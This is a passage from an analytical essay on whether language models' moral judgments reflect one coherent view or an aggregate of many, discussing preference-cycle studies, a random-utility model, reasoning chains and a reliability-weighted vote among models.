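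Much of the apparent conflict with Wasson and colleagues' findings comes from method. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two presentations of each pair before testing, which removes the effect that upset most of the rankings in the other study. They also counted cycles in individual triples, while Wasson and colleagues required all 35 triples in a set of seven acts to be free of cycles. If 1% of triples cycle, independently of one another, about 30% of sets will fail that test. By the more lenient measure, GPT-5.2 had cycles in only 2 of 420 triples, well within the range Mazeika and colleagues report.

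The options also matter. Wasson and colleagues compared wrongs of roughly equal severity, which are hard to rank, whereas a list that ranges from pet parrots to the legal rights of AI systems probably includes many easier comparisons.

A low rate of cycles also leaves the main question open, because of the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit to the choices. It assigns each outcome a random utility U, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

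P(x>y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the difference in means, measured against the combined spread, into a probability. The model picks x more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, so its majority choices always form a single ranking. But every draw of the utilities also puts the outcomes in some order, so the formula describes a mixture of rankings too. Choices that fit it could come from one agent with noisy preferences or from a crowd whose rankings cluster around a common one. Mazeika and colleagues read the fit as evidence of the model's own values. It is just as good evidence of a population that mostly agrees.

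### Reasoning before an answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In Anna's case, a model could use that chain to set out all three judges' views and then combine them, which it can't do in a one-token answer. It could count their opinions on the premises, which would lead it to blame her, or count their opinions on the conclusion, which would clear her. Either way, the model would form its verdict from several people's judgments instead of giving one person's.

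There is some evidence that reasoning models work through several points of view. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary assistants built on the same pretrained models. They gave the models 8,262 problems and had another language model look for signs of conversation in the reasoning, including shifts of perspective and reconciliation (integrating conflicting views). For the same problem and a similar length of text, reconciliation was 19 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in its counterpart, and 34 points more common in QwQ-32B.

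In further experiments, small pretrained models developed conversational habits when rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. So Kim and colleagues think this kind of reasoning emerges because it works. They compare it to a group of people who solve problems better because they disagree.

The comparison with a group is less secure as evidence about whether reasoning aggregates moral judgments. The reported tests used problems from mathematics, logic, science and instruction following, but no moral dilemmas. In mathematics, training rewards whichever way of settling an internal dispute leads to the right answer. Anna's case has no known right answer to check against, so some other part of training, such as raters' preferences, would have to determine how disputes are settled.

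It is also unclear whose perspectives these are. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence and then generated an objection that the draft added an idea that wasn't in the original. A careful editor working alone does the same. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a model simulates a group directly or simulates a single mind that imagines a group. In the second case, the result is one character's considered opinion, even if the text includes opposing arguments.

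The chain also has no fixed set of views and no stated rule for combining them. A second run may bring in other views or consider the same ones in a different order, and this can change its conclusion, just as the order of questions can in a chat. Even if one run reaches a verdict, the next can reach a different one.

The studies in this section provide little evidence about how stable such verdicts are. Russo and colleagues included two models that reason before answering, o1 and o3-mini. These models' verdicts were about as far from the human spread of opinion as those of GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make moral rankings more consistent. Their method can't answer this because it reads the probabilities of the first token, before any reasoning.

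Sampling complete answers could help show whether a model's moral answers look like one view, many coherent views, or neither. Sampling a hundred answers to each of the 126 pairs, with the situations in both orders, would take 25,200 answers per model and estimate each probability to within about ten percentage points in most cases. If reasoning settles on one view, the probabilities should move toward 0 or 1 and stay there when the order is swapped. If each run instead reasons from a different view, the verdicts should keep varying but fit a mixture of coherent views. If a verdict depends on which consideration comes up first, it might still change with the order.

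### A vote among models

A chain of reasoning leaves some things unstated, which we can see by comparing it with a fully explicit system. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the judgments of four or five language models on 42,501 dilemmas, again from the Reddit forum. Each model scores how acceptable an act is, from 0 to 1, under each of five approaches to ethics, such as utilitarianism or common sense. The system combines these scores into one probability that the act is acceptable, which a threshold can turn into a yes or a no.

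The rule between them weights each model by its estimated reliability. It assumes that every act is either acceptable or not, and that each model's scores cluster around one value for acceptable acts and another for unacceptable ones. It starts with a guess at these values and uses them to compute the probability that each act is acceptable. It then re-estimates the values from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

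In one run, GPT-4o-mini's scores centered on 0.66 for acceptable acts and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while those of an older model, Llama 2 13B, centered on 0.53 and 0.40. Given the spreads Yuan and colleagues report, a score of 0.66 from GPT-4o-mini multiplies the odds that an act is acceptable by almost 5, and a score of 0.53 from the Llama model multiplies them by only about 1.3. The rule isn't anonymous, because a score's effect depends on which model gave it. Since the rule multiplies, it is closer to logarithmic pooling than to averaging.

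Yuan and colleagues don't claim the result is morally correct. Reliability means agreement with the other models, so a bias they all share would look like reliability. The weighting does protect against some bad models. When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, its extreme scores dominated a simple average but barely affected the weighted result.

Since the same models answer every question, List and Pettit's problem can arise in full. Suppose three equally reliable models give the same answers as Anna's three judges and rate the three questions as separate cases. With no initial lean either way and a threshold of one half, the system returns the majority's inconsistent answers. The inconsistency here clearly comes from combining the models' ratings.

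The verdict is also clearly that of the chatbots on the committee, not of the people who wrote on Reddit or in the models' training text. Yuan and colleagues even brought one member's judgments closer to the consensus by adjusting how Llama 2 13B represents the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". Its agreement on deontology, measured by a standard score out of 100, rose from 38 to 59.

The same treatment failed with a committee of four Llama models, which had disagreed too much to begin with. The model that the researchers adjusted agreed slightly less than before. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method doesn't create a consensus where none exists. But the formula still gives a probability for every dilemma, so a user who saw only the output might not know that the committee had failed to agree.
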